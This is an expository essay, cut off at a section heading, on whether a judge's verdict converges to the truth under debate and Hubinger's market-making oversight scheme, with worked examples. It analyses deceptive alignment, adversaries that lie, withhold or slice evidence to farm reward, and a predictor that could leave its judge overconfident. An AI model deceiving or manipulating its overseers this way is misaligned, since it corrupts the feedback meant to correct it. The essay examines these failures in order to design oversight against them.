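# Whether a judge's verdict converges on the truth when successive adversaries keep arguing

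## The question and the ideas it rests on

In several proposals for supervising advanced AI systems, a person has to rule on a question that she cannot answer from her own knowledge. She listens to systems that know more than she does, and each of them gains something by changing her mind. Whether anyone should trust her final opinion depends on how her view changes as the arguments accumulate.

The arrangement does not need AI. Suppose a town councillor must decide whether an old footbridge is safe to reopen. She knows nothing about bridges and puts the chance that it is safe at 60%. The council hires structural engineers who come before her one at a time, and each is paid more the further they move her from the opinion she held when they arrived. The first shows her photographs of rust on the cables, and she drops to 20%. She can now move much further up than down, so the second engineer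 looks for evidence that the bridge is safe and explains that the photographs show an outer casing that carries no load. She rises to 80%. A third tells her that spring floods may have washed out the riverbed around one pier, which brings her down to 45%. A fourth produces a diver's report that the pier is intact, which brings her back to 80%. The fifth and sixth engineers can think of nothing that would move her by more than a point or two.

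The councillor is the *judge*, the person (or model) whose final opinion counts. Her *verdict* is her probability that the answer is yes, after the arguments so far. Each engineer is an *adversary*. The second engineer's reply to the first is a *refutation*, a later argument that makes the judge withdraw the weight she gave to an earlier one. An argument can also be outweighed without being refuted. If the second engineer had said only that the bridge passed a load test last year, the councillor's verdict might also have risen to 80%, but she would still have given the rust some weight.

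### Debate as a way to supervise stronger systems

The idea of putting AI systems in the engineers' place goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI. A person can train a system on some tasks by showing it what to do, as when she labels photographs. On other tasks she can only judge the result. For example, she may be unable to program a robot to do a backflip but still recognise a clean landing. On harder tasks she cannot even recognise success, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for her to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be hard to judge or have flaws of its own, and so may need a further critic. Irving and colleagues took debate to be the natural limit of this series, with critics answering critics until the person has enough information to decide.

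*Scalable oversight* is the general problem of giving accurate feedback to a system when the people giving it have limited skill and time. OpenAI's 2018 announcement *AI safety via debate* gave the examples of an agent working in a computer-security environment and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take people five to fifteen days. An agent with the wrong aims could sabotage the research by producing false results, and the staff could not check everything it did. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched how training by debate might support an argument that such an agent is safe. They did not think anyone could yet make the argument strongly, and one of the assumptions they listed is that human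 judgments reward correct answers reliably enough.

In the debate game, two debaters, usually copies of one model, see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues suggested an instruction for the judge such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Since human time is expensive, a second model trained to predict human judgments could decide most of the debates. After training, nobody needs to hold the debate, because its purpose was to produce a model whose opening answer would survive one.

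Irving and colleagues use the running example of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans toward it. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure at any of these steps, but before the last one would have been missing something that mattered. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate continue, even if the judge already feels sure, until a debater resigns on their turn because they do not believe another statement could change the judge's mind.

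Alice and Bob never discuss most of the subject, including the beaches and the summer weather in Alaska. Each picks the reply that most damages the opponent's case, so the debate follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compared this with Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between two strong players gives evidence about which opening was better, even to an amateur who can only count the final score. The comparison depends on the players being strong and on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

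### One adversary after another

The councillor's engineers are doing something a little different from Alice and Bob. Two years after the debate paper, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of their game in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model produces an argument meant to change the judge's mind as much as possible, the judge hears it, and the model then looks for the argument that will do most to move her from her new position. (More exactly, a second model, the *predictor*, forecasts where the judge will end up, and the adversary's reward depends on how wrong its argument proves the forecast. Hubinger compared the forecast to a price in a prediction market.)

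In a two-sided debate, each debater picks an answer and must defend it throughout. If Alice had answered Bob's "Bali" with "Wait, no… Hawaii!", she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten her original answer. An adversary in Hubinger's version instead argues against whatever the current verdict is. If an argument for yes succeeds, the next one will probably be for no, and the same model may make both within a minute.

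This removes a motive for dishonesty that ordinary debaters have, since a debater who has lied needs the lie to stand until the end. Irving and colleagues had already noticed this motive and sketched a variant with a new pair of debaters at every step, so that the Alice of step seven would have no reason to cover for a lie by the Alice of step two. They also saw that the judge would then have to score single statements in the middle of an argument, which is harder than judging the whole. An amateur who can easily say who won a game of Go may have no idea which move lost it. In Hubinger's version the judge doesn't have to score statements, because the reward comes from changes in her opinion. But the method relies more on that opinion, which is now both the result of the exercise and the signal from which the speakers learn what to say. If something irrelevant easily moves her, the adversary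 gets the highest reward by supplying it.

When a question has many possible answers, two debaters present the judge with only two positions, while a stream of adversaries can present any position that might convince her. For this reason, Hubinger expected a stream of adversaries to bring her verdict closer to what she would think after full reflection. The advantage is smaller on a yes-or-no question, which has only two answers to defend.

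### Three questions inside the word "converge"

Someone who asks whether the judge's verdict converges may want to know whether it stops changing, what it settles on, or whether the final verdict is true. People often ask all three questions at once. But a verdict can stop changing and still be false, and evidence about one question is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

**Does the verdict stop moving?** A verdict *settles* when no available argument would move it, or the forecast of it, by more than some small amount. Irving and colleagues regarded this as necessary for debate to work. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, they argued, the method has failed. An experimenter can measure settling by asking the judge for her opinion after every statement. CeSIA's *Debate*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes two ways a verdict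 can fail to settle. The judge may always feel that she needs more information before she can decide, or each new argument may surprise her and persuade her so thoroughly that she sides with whoever spoke last.

The word *available* in the definition means that a verdict is settled only relative to the speakers. The councillor's verdict settled at 80% because the fifth and sixth engineers had nothing effective to say, and perhaps better engineers would have had. The definition also considers only one further argument at a time. Suppose that the footbridge's anchor bolts came from a certain foundry, and that the foundry sold brittle steel that year. Neither fact alone would worry the councillor. If each engineer may make only one short point, none of them earns anything by raising either fact, and her verdict stays where it is, although the two facts together would have changed it.

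**Where does it stop?** Hubinger's answer was "a sort of reflective equilibrium". The term comes from moral philosophy, where John Rawls used it for a method of revising both one's judgments about cases and one's general principles until they agree. In the fuller version, a person considers every principle she might plausibly adopt, together with all the relevant arguments. For the judge, *reflective equilibrium* means the opinion she would hold after hearing every relevant argument on the question. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever reach such a state. A settled verdict is at best a substitute for it, because the adversaries offer the arguments that move the judge most, and these may not include every relevant argument.

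A judge may also have more than one such opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls accepted that one person might have several equilibria, and that the judgments she starts from, or the "course of reflection itself", could affect the principles she settles on. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 study that gives this some experimental support. Professional philosophers' judgments varied with the order and framing of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. Order matters more than usual for a judge who faces successive adversaries, because each one chooses what she hears next to try to change her mind. If she could settle on either of two opinions, the adversaries' choices help determine which one she reaches.

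The bridge will either hold or not, whatever the councillor believes after hearing everyone. Her verdict is a probability, so it can be closer to or further from the truth without being simply right or wrong. If she settles on a 95% probability that the bridge will hold, she is close to the truth if it is sound and dangerously wrong if it is not. If she settles on 50%, she at least misleads nobody. Irving and colleagues made the same distinction, treating honest ignorance as acceptable and successful lies as potentially disastrous. They wanted judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard, provided the debater can defend the admission. Without that condition, debate would be useless because pleading ignorance would always win.

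Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Critics of Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium objected that a person's beliefs could fit together perfectly and still be false, and that someone who began with a firm conviction in favour of killing at random might still hold it at equilibrium. Advocates mostly reply that the method can justify a moral belief and that they never claimed it tracks moral truth perfectly. Rawls himself called it "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. That reply is available for questions of value, where there may be no fact beyond what people would accept on full reflection. If there is none, asking where the judge's reflection ends is the same as asking what is true. The reply doesn't help with a factual question like the one about the bridge.

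So a verdict may settle on a false answer. It may also be right the whole time without strictly settling, as when the judge's confidence that a bridge is sound keeps moving between 85% and 95%, and the bridge is in fact sound. The designer of the procedure has to choose what counts as a small movement, and a loose enough choice will make almost any verdict look settled.

There are three competing views. The first is that the verdict settles on the truth, because later speakers benefit from refuting earlier false claims. The second is that it settles on whatever this particular judge finds most persuasive, true or false. The third is that it need not settle, because for every verdict there may be some argument that would change the judge's mind.

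## How the market-making procedure works

The town council paid its engineers for moving the councillor's opinion. Hubinger's procedure instead rewards the adversary for moving a forecast of her final opinion. Suppose the first engineer is about to show her photographs of the rusty cables, and anyone who knows the bridge also knows that the next engineer will explain about the outer casing. Her opinion will fall and then recover. A good forecast of her final opinion therefore hardly moves, and the first engineer gets almost no reward for the photographs under Hubinger's rules.

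The procedure trains two models together, the predictor and the adversary. In the simplest version that *AI safety via market making* describes, the question has a yes-or-no answer, and one training run goes like this:

1. The predictor reads the question, along with any arguments already on the record, and states a probability pₜ that the judge will finally answer yes. This is the price. (The subscript t counts the steps, starting from 0.)
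2. The adversary reads the same record, puts whatever queries it needs to the predictor, and writes an argument.
3. The argument joins the record, and the run returns to step 1. The loop ends when the price stops changing, or after a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge reads the whole record and gives her own probability of yes, written p*.

The judge gives a verdict only once in each run, at the end. After many runs on many questions, the developers discard the adversary and keep the predictor, which answers a new question with its initial prediction, before any arguments. If training has worked, that prediction equals the verdict the judge would have given after the full sequence of arguments.

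At first the adversary saw only the current price. Hubinger later added the queries in step 2 because he decided that the adversary needed to be able to ask the predictor about any question. The adversary can use them to test a draft argument by asking what the price would be with that argument on the record. It can also quote the predictor's answers to smaller questions as part of an argument. This lets a short record cover much more material, but the judge must then trust answers that she has not checked.

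### The two losses

Each model has a *loss*, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. The predictor's loss at each step is

−p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ)

with natural logarithms. The first term grows when the price is low and the judge ends up leaning towards yes, and the second grows when the price is high and she ends up leaning towards no. The slope of the whole expression, as the price changes, is (pₜ − p*) / (pₜ(1 − pₜ)). That is negative when the price is below the verdict, positive when it is above, and zero only when the two match, so the predictor does best by stating the judge's final verdict exactly.

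The predictor often cannot tell which verdict is coming, and its average loss is then lowest when the price equals the average of the possible verdicts. If the judge would end at 0.9 in half the runs and at 0.1 in the other half, the best price is 0.5, a verdict she never reaches. A price of 0.5 may therefore mean that the judge will stay undecided, or that she will become nearly certain in a direction the predictor cannot foresee.

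The adversary's loss is simpler:

−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The adversary's loss is the distance between the price before its argument and the price after it, with a minus sign because training makes losses small and the adversary is supposed to make the distance large. The direction of the change doesn't matter. The last step has no next price, so Hubinger suggested either using the judge's verdict p* in its place or running the predictor once more. The choice depends on the training method. If the method gives the adversary only its score, the judge's verdict is enough. Other methods trace how a small change in the argument would have changed the next price. They need that price to come from a network whose computation the training process can follow, which rules out a human judge.

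Here is a made-up run. A museum curator, who is the judge, has to say whether an old map is genuine.

| Step | Price | The adversary's next argument | Predictor's loss | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | The watermark belongs to a paper mill of the right period | 0.693 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | The ink contains a pigment that nobody made before 1900 | 0.570 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 0.33 | The pigment appears only where a restorer repaired the map in the 1950s | 0.932 | −0.42 |
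| 3 | 0.75 | A dealer once expressed doubts, without giving reasons | 0.562 | 0 |

The curator then reads all four arguments and gives a probability of 0.75. The predictor's loss at step 2, for example, is −0.75 × log 0.33 − 0.25 × log 0.67, or 0.831 + 0.100. The adversary's loss at step 1 is −|0.33 − 0.80|. Step 3 has no next price, so the curator's 0.75 is used instead. The price at step 3 is also 0.75, so the adversary's loss there is 0.

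The predictor's loss at step 3 is 0.562 even though its forecast was perfect. This is the lowest loss the formula allows for a verdict of 0.75, because the curator remains unsure. Training can remove only the excess over that minimum, which is 0.131 at step 0, 0.007 at step 1 and 0.369 at step 2. The worst mistake came right after the pigment argument, when the predictor lowered its price as though nobody would mention the restorer. A better predictor would have anticipated that someone would and stayed near 0.75 throughout.

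In that case the adversary would have earned nothing at any step. Its rewards in the table all come from the predictor's errors, and each time the predictor learns to expect an argument, that argument stops paying. Hubinger called the adversary's objective highly unstable for this reason, and expected the adversary to be of little use once training was finished. (Whether training ever arrives at this state is disputed, since an adversary that earns nothing loses nothing by trying something new.)

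Neither formula has a term for whether the map is genuine. The predictor's target is the curator's number after all the arguments, so if a forged map would leave her at 0.75, then 0.75 is the correct prediction for a forged map. The truth can affect the prediction only through the arguments and how she responds to them.

The stopping rule also affects what the predictor learns. If every run ended after two arguments, the curator would have read about the watermark and the pigment but not about the restorer, and might have said 0.33. The predictor would have learned to forecast opinions formed on two arguments, even if further arguments would have changed them. In the discussion below the post, Hubinger said he had the other rule in mind, where the run continues until the price converges. Even under that rule, someone could ask the finished predictor a question that takes the judge longer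 to settle than any in training. Hubinger said he could not really say what would happen then. He guessed that if the predictor was truly trying to report the judge's opinion after some number of steps, it would give something like an average over arguments of many lengths, with less weight on the long ones.

### The market analogy

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens. If a yes share costs $p, a no share costs $(1 − p), and p serves as the market's probability for the event. Hubinger imagined a trader with a small budget B who can also do something that changes the event's probability from p to pₐ. He trades first and acts afterwards. If his action will make the event more likely, he buys B/p yes shares, each worth pₐ on average. If it will make the event less likely, he buys B/(1 − p) no shares, each worth 1 − pₐ. By picking the better side he can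 expect

B · max( pₐ/p , (1 − pₐ)/(1 − p) )

When he can change nothing, pₐ equals p and he merely gets his money back.

Suppose traders are betting on whether a football match will go ahead on Saturday. The price is 0.90, and one trader has $100 and a padlock for the stadium gates. He buys 1,000 "no" shares at ten cents each, locks the gates and collects $1,000. But if other traders know about the padlock, they will buy "no" shares before he does, and the price will fall while the gates are still open. If they also know that the groundskeeper owns bolt cutters, the price will rise again. Once the price settles, it accounts for the padlock and the bolt cutters, even if nobody has used either. Hubinger concluded that a stable price is approximately the probability of the event after everyone has done all they can to influence it.

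He then took the event to be the judge's final answer. Arguments are the ways of interfering with the event, the predictor is the market maker who sets the price, and the adversary is the trader. A stable price would then be an estimate of the judge's reflective equilibrium, accounting even for arguments that nobody had presented.

The trader's incentives match the adversary's closely but not exactly, because the trader's return rises faster for moves towards the less likely side. At a price of 0.80, a trader with $100 who could either raise the probability to 1 or lower it to 0.65 would expect to end with $125 by raising it and $175 by lowering it. The adversary's loss measures only how far the probability moves, so the adversary would score 0.20 for the rise and 0.15 for the fall. The trader would therefore choose the argument that lowers the price, and the adversary the one that raises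 it. But neither gains anything when no argument moves the price, and the reasoning about stable prices requires only that.

Hubinger also pointed out that a market stays open, whereas a run of the procedure ends after a limited number of steps. He answered that if the run continues until the price converges, no single further argument could move the price much, because the adversary would already have used it. This depends on how good the adversary is at finding arguments.

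The idea of betting on a judge's opinion predates Hubinger's post. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate paper, wrote *Of arguments and wagers* in 2014 and republished it in 2020. In it, Alice and Bob disagree, and each wants to convince Judy, who has little time. Judy asks them to bet on whom she would agree with if she heard them out. If one of them refuses an even bet, she can treat the matter as settled. If both accept, she listens, and whoever persuades her wins the money. Christiano explicitly says that the bet is about what Judy will believe, not the facts themselves.

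Judy learns more by looking for the odds at which both sides will bet. Suppose each side is confident enough to risk $2 to win $1. Judy can take the other side of both bets. Whoever persuades her collects $1 from her and the loser pays her $2, so she gains $1 whatever she decides. She can raise the stakes until either they agree on the odds, from which she learns how likely she is to be convinced, or her guaranteed profit is large enough to pay for her time. Christiano also allowed the same method for settling disputes about smaller claims within the argument, and suggested replacing dollars with a budget of minutes of Judy's attention.

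A commenter on the post objected that the odds would partly reflect which of the two experts was richer and so able to bear more risk. Christiano replied that this does no harm provided someone on each side is willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. He also acknowledged that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, but that Judy is in trouble if both want to mislead her in the same direction. Hubinger's adversary has no side of its own, and its reward for restoring a true answer is as large as its reward for overturning one. The procedure therefore needs some argument that can restore the true answer, but not an expert who happens to favour the truth.

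### Paying a liar

While working on the idea, Hubinger found that it resembled an old proposal by the researcher Katja Grace, *How to buy a truth from a liar*. In Grace's problem, you want the answer to a yes-or-no question, but only someone you do not trust has the evidence. You can check that each piece of evidence he shows you is real, but he chooses which pieces to show and has enough to make a case for either answer.

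Grace's solution is to pay the liar every time you change your mind within an agreed period. Suppose the period is about to end, you believe the answer is yes, and the evidence he has kept back would convince you that it is no. He could earn one more payment by showing it to you. A liar who wants as much money as possible will therefore leave you with the conclusion that the full evidence supports, though perhaps without showing you all of it. He may also care what you end up believing, so the payments have to be large enough to outweigh that.

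The liar in turn has a reason to distrust you, because you could listen to everything, privately change your mind, and refuse to admit it. Grace suggests tying your stated belief to something that leaves you worse off if you misreport it. For example, you could commit to betting on that belief, or to acting on it if the period ends with no more evidence. Hubinger's version avoids this problem because the predictor reports the change of mind, the adversary's reward isn't deducted from the predictor's score, and a false report increases the predictor's loss.

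Hubinger's task is also harder because an adversary can write anything, including falsehoods that the judge cannot check, whereas Grace's liar can select evidence but cannot invent it.

By Hubinger's account, Christiano eventually decided that Grace's proposal was untenable, because a liar who thinks ahead will split the information into arbitrarily small pieces. Suppose he holds six documents of equal weight, three for yes and three for no, each of which triples the odds of the answer it supports, and you start very slightly on the side of no. If he shows you the three yes documents and then the three no documents, you change your mind twice. If he alternates them one at a time, you change it six times. If he can cut each document in half and alternate the halves, you change it twelve times, and smaller pieces would produce still more changes, without limit. You end up back where you started,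 but you have rewarded him for every change. If the period ends before he has shown you everything, you won't have seen all the evidence.

Hubinger's reward depends on how far the price moves. This limits what an adversary can gain by releasing its information in small pieces, but an adversary that adds up its rewards over the whole run still does better that way. With the same documents and a price that simply follows the evidence so far, presenting each side in one block moves the price from 0.50 to 0.96 and back, a total movement of 0.93. Alternating single documents gives six moves of 0.25, or 1.5 in total. Alternating half-documents gives 1.61, and finer slices bring the total closer to 1.65 but never past it.

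### Why the adversary must be myopic

Hubinger's answer is to make the adversary *myopic*, meaning that it maximises the reward of the present step and ignores all later steps. It then has no reason to save evidence. Given the six documents, it would put all three yes documents into its first argument, because that moves the price furthest at that step, and all three no documents into its second. The price might still swing widely, but the judge would have all the evidence after two steps.

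An adversary that thinks ahead could also deliberately make a weak argument so that it could earn more later by refuting it. Christiano had met the same difficulty in *Adversarial collaboration*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital that came from his blog on controlling AI and drew partly on conversations with Grace. In the article, one team of clever employees proposes a plan and another team tries to convince the employer that it is bad. If the plan is rejected, the employer should hire a new team to propose the next one, so that the old team can't earn more as a result of the rejection. Myopia has the same effect without new hires, because a myopic model gives its own later rewards no more weight than a stranger's.

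The procedure depends on an unusual, myopic kind of model, which Hubinger regarded as closer to an advantage than a weakness because he thought almost any approach to training safe AI would need some form of myopia. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, probably requires a model that does not look beyond the current *episode*, meaning one complete task or debate. A model that does look beyond it might behave well in training only so that its developers release it, and then pursue other aims, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. Two-sided debate needs the same safeguard, since a debater has to plan several moves ahead within a debate but must not plan for what comes after.

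Someone inspecting a debater has to work out how far ahead it plans, which Hubinger thought would be very difficult. In market making, the adversary has no legitimate reason to plan over several steps, so the inspector only has to detect whether it does. This is Hubinger's main reason for preferring market making to debate as a way of preventing deception. The reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that an inspector can recognise planning inside a model, which Hubinger did not test.

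He also meant myopia in a strict sense. The adversary must take the predictor as given and ignore how its own habits have shaped what the predictor expects. The dispute over whether training reaches the intended end state is partly about whether ordinary training would produce such an adversary.

Hubinger also requires the predictor to be myopic, meaning that it should forecast as though its forecast had no effect on anything. In practice a forecast can influence the verdict, because the adversary sees the price and may quote the predictor's answers to the judge. Even a perfect forecast has a loss of 0.562 when the verdict is 0.75, as in the curator's case, but only 0.056 when the verdict is 0.99. A predictor that chose its prices for their effects would therefore have a lower loss if it left the judge overconfident.

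### Open-ended answers

A system that answers only yes or no, without an explanation, is of limited use, especially since it will sometimes be wrong. Hubinger therefore extended the procedure to questions with any answer the judge could write down. The steps stay the same, but the predictor now gives a probability to every possible text the judge might write as her final answer. Language models can do this because they already assign probabilities to continuations of a text. If the judge's final answer is A, the predictor's loss is −log of the probability it gave to A.

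The adversary's loss becomes −KL(M(Qₜ₊₁) ‖ M(Qₜ)), where M is the predictor and Qₜ is the question with the record up to step t. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how badly the old forecast predicts the new one. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old.

Suppose an investigator has to say what caused a fire, and the predictor gives 0.6 to faulty wiring, 0.3 to arson and 0.1 to lightning. An argument that moves 0.4 from wiring to arson scores 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.3), which is 0.37. Moving the same 0.4 from wiring to lightning scores 0.59, because lightning started with a lower probability than arson. If the investigator finally writes "lightning", the predictor loses 2.30 on its first forecast and 0.69 on its forecast after the lightning argument.

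This reward also has no ceiling, whereas an adversary in the yes-or-no version can earn at most 1 at a step. In the open-ended version, raising an answer's probability from one in a million to near certainty would earn almost 14. This gives the adversary a strong incentive to look for answers that nobody had considered. That is useful when the neglected answer is right, but it also creates more chances to persuade the judge of something bizarre.

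After training, the predictor can write an answer drawn from the judge's likely final views, whereas the simpler version gave users a number. Hubinger hoped that fine-tuning an existing language model would be enough to train both parts, and called for experiments to test this. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) later implemented a version of the procedure with language models.

### Questioning the previous adversary

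So far, the only check on an adversary's lying is the chance that a later argument will expose the lie. To improve that chance, Hubinger borrowed *cross-examination* from earlier work on debate. Each argument comes with a copy of the adversary saved when it wrote the argument. The next adversary can question the copy to look for contradictions, or use *transparency tools*, which examine a model's internal computations, to look for signs that the earlier adversary knew its claim was false.

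In the curator example, the price still falls from 0.80 to 0.33 if the adversary made up the test that found the modern pigment. The next adversary then asks the saved copy which laboratory did the test and where on the map the sample came from, gets inconsistent answers, and reports this to the curator. If the predictor now expects her to disregard the test, the price returns to about 0.80, and the adversary that exposed the lie earns 0.47.

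The adversary that told the lie also earned 0.47, and it keeps that reward. Lying is deterred because the predictor learns over many runs that invented tests are exposed and do not affect the final verdict. Its prediction then stops moving when an adversary cites one, so the lie earns nothing. Per-step myopia should also help, since the saved copy gains nothing in that run by maintaining the lie.

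Hubinger claimed only that this would discourage lies that will be caught, and hoped that would include every lie. The method also applies only to statements the adversary knows are false. If the adversary sincerely misread a real test, its answers may be consistent and its internal computations will show no sign of deceit, so someone has to find the mistake itself.

Cross-examination does nothing to keep the predictor honest, and the predictor is the model that people will use. Hubinger therefore adds a term to the predictor's loss that rises with the judge's estimate of the probability that the predictor is not behaving myopically. The adversary's loss gets a similar term, and the predictor helps the judge make both estimates. This help will be poor early in training. Hubinger expected it to improve as the predictor got better at anticipating the judge's considered opinions, provided that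 its training included plenty of questions about oversight. When a commenter pressed him on how to train a model to be myopic, he pointed to this check and to cross-examination, and said that whether they would work was "still pretty unknown".

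## The case that the surviving answer is the true one

Cross-examination can expose an adversary that knows its claim is false. The broader case for the procedure is that it also removes honest mistakes, bad reasoning and misleading selections of fact, because a later adversary can earn something by correcting them. In steps, the argument is:

1. Whenever the judge holds a false answer, some argument would show her what is wrong with it. (About the arguments that exist.)
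2. An adversary will find this argument, because moving the judge back to the truth pays as much as moving her the same distance away from it. (About the adversary.)
3. The judge accepts the argument when she hears it. (About the judge.)
4. Over many runs the predictor learns to expect the correction, and its price allows for it in advance. (About the predictor.)
5. So a misleading argument no longer moves the price, and an adversary earns nothing by making it.
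6. So if the price reaches a point from which no argument can move it, it has settled on the true answer.

The last two steps follow from the four premises. Only one premise is explicitly about the judge, but whether a useful correction exists also depends on her, since she must be able to follow it. The conclusion holds only if the price stops moving, which the premises do not guarantee.

An example from the discussion under *AI safety via market making* shows how the steps fit together. A judge wants the sum of 100 numbers, which is really about 1,000. An adversary tells her that it picked two at random, got 20 and 30, and so expects a total of about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest. The commenter who proposed the example worried that if this moved her even slightly, the adversary would have a reason to say it. Hubinger replied that deceiving her temporarily does no lasting harm,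 as long as another argument would correct her. The next adversary could show her twenty more of the numbers, none above 15. Once the predictor expects this correction, the trick earns the adversary nothing, as with the invented laboratory test in section 2.

### Why a correction should exist, and why someone should offer it

In Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, the liar is paid each time you change your mind, so he forgoes a payment if he leaves you with the wrong conclusion. Grace noted that this requires only some chance that seeing all the evidence would change your mind. If he earns $1,000 for each change of mind and the remaining evidence has a one-in-five chance of changing yours, he expects to earn $200 more by showing it than by hiding it. Grace thought the scheme would work even for questions about what ought to be done, since the liar doesn't have to share or understand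 your values.

Grace's liar can only choose among real pieces of evidence. When speakers can also invent evidence, the argument depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' debate paper, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A false claim has to fit everything the judge could check, so a critic needs to find only one place where it doesn't. If a dealer invents an eighteenth-century owner for a map and gives him an address, a critic wins by showing that the house was not built until 1840. The claim is plausible for many lies, though some errors may take too much work to find.

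Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, worked out what follows if experts lose nothing by being honest and lose more the further a lie is from the truth. In this model, a decision-maker chooses between two options. The experts know which is better for her, but each wants a particular choice.

Suppose a couple are deciding whether to buy a house. The seller's agent wants them to buy it, and a rival agent wants them not to. Each agent gains 5 points if the couple make the decision that agent prefers, and loses 1 point for every thousand dollars of exaggeration. The seller's agent speaks first and values the house at two thousand dollars more than the asking price. The couple will believe him unless the rival values it at five thousand or more below the asking price. If he is telling the truth, she would have to exaggerate by seven thousand, losing 7 points to gain 5,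 so she doesn't try. If the house is really worth one thousand less than the asking price, she needs to exaggerate by only four thousand, so she does and wins. The seller's agent has then lost 3 points by lying and gained nothing. Since he can foresee this, he tells the truth, and the rival has no need to exaggerate either.

Vaccari proved that when opposed experts speak in turn, each in front of the other, there is always an *equilibrium* of this kind, meaning a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. A single expert always wastes effort on persuasion. Consulting several experts privately can avoid this waste, but not if they can discuss their stories beforehand. Among simple arrangements, only the public sequence of opposed experts avoids the waste even when experts can collude. Resistance to collusion matters when the successive adversaries are all copies of one model.

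The result depends on how much experts lose by lying. If they lose nothing, the decision-maker learns nothing in the cases where every expert wants her to choose wrongly, and no arrangement is efficient. Hubinger's adversaries lose nothing by exaggeration as such. They risk only that exposure will cancel the effect of the lie, so the procedure works only if lies are easier to refute than to maintain.

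Even if refutations are easy, someone still has to propose the true answer. A stream of adversaries is more likely to do so than two debaters, who might defend wiring and arson as causes of the fire in section 2 and never mention lightning. For this reason, Hubinger thought the resulting equilibrium was probably better than debate's, but he said he did not believe this very strongly.

*From Competition to Coordination* makes the case with a market in which language models trade on a claim by adding evidence or reasoning. The most profitable trade is supposed to be a truthful one, which would make truth-seeking the equilibrium and replace the contest of persuasion. But the paper describes the price as converging to a collective belief about the truth. Truthful trades are the most profitable only if truthful contributions are the ones that move that belief, which is the same premise the case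 needs about the judge.

### A judge for whom the argument works

An ideal judge who updates by Bayes' rule accepts good corrections, which real people often fail to do. The opposing view starts from those failures. Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds, where 3 to 1 for yes is a probability of 0.75. For each piece of evidence, the judge multiplies her odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer is yes divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is no.

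Suppose the judge has to decide whether a village well is contaminated and starts at even odds, a probability of 0.50. Three laboratories test the well independently. The first result is four times as likely from a contaminated well as from a clean one, which raises her odds of contamination to 4 to 1, or 0.80. The second is eight times as likely from a clean well, so her odds fall to 1 to 2, or 0.33. The third is six times as likely from a contaminated well, so she ends at 3 to 1, or 0.75.

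An adversary who wanted to alarm the villagers as little as possible might present the second laboratory's result first, which would lower the judge's probability to 0.11. The first laboratory's result would then raise it to 0.33, and the third's to 0.75. Because 4 × 1/8 × 6 is 3 in any order, the adversaries can affect her intermediate probabilities but not her final one, provided that she hears all three results.

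The order of the arguments doesn't change the final odds, even though a refutation isn't independent of the argument it refutes. The museum curator in section 2 moved through the same four probabilities. The watermark multiplied her odds by 4, the modern pigment by 1/8, and the news that the pigment appeared only in a repaired patch by 6. If she had heard about the repair before the pigment, it might have left her probability at 0.80, and the pigment, which she could now explain, might have lowered it only to 0.75. The separate ratios change with the order because each depends on what she already knows, but their product is still 3. Such a judge needs no special talent for accepting refutations, because she withdraws the weight she gave to the pigment simply by taking account of everything she has heard.

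The judge's opinion also settles. If she expected the next piece of evidence to raise her probability on average, she should have raised it already, so her present probability must equal the expected value of her next one. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, build this condition into their model of rival persuaders. A quantity with this property is a *martingale*, and by a standard theorem a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1.

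There is also a limit on how much her probability can change along the way. If she starts at probability p, the squares of all her later changes add up, on average, to at most p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if she starts at 0.50. A change of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to that sum, so she can expect at most 25 changes of that size or larger, however many adversaries speak. She can expect fewer than three changes of thirty points or more.

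The guarantee holds only if the judge allows for how the adversaries choose their evidence. If she treats a hand-picked test result as if it were random, her present opinion is no longer the average of her future ones, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The value she settles on is the probability that the answer is yes, given all the evidence she will ever hear. For the well, that is 0.75 if no more tests are possible. No one with the same evidence could do better, but if her starting odds and ratios are accurate, one in four wells with these results is clean, and this may be one of them.

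Her verdict reaches the truth only if the evidence is decisive. Ten more independent tests, each right four times in five, would typically give eight right results and two wrong ones, multiplying her odds in favour of the truth by 4⁶, or 4,096. With an endless supply of such tests, her probability would converge to 0 or 1, whichever was correct. For this judge, then, the argument's conclusion should be that a verdict nothing can move is the probability the available evidence supports. Even that assumes that all the evidence comes out. Facts that matter only in combination, like the footbridge's bolts and the foundry that made them, may never earn any single adversary a reward, so they may not come out.

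### Rival parties who hold the facts

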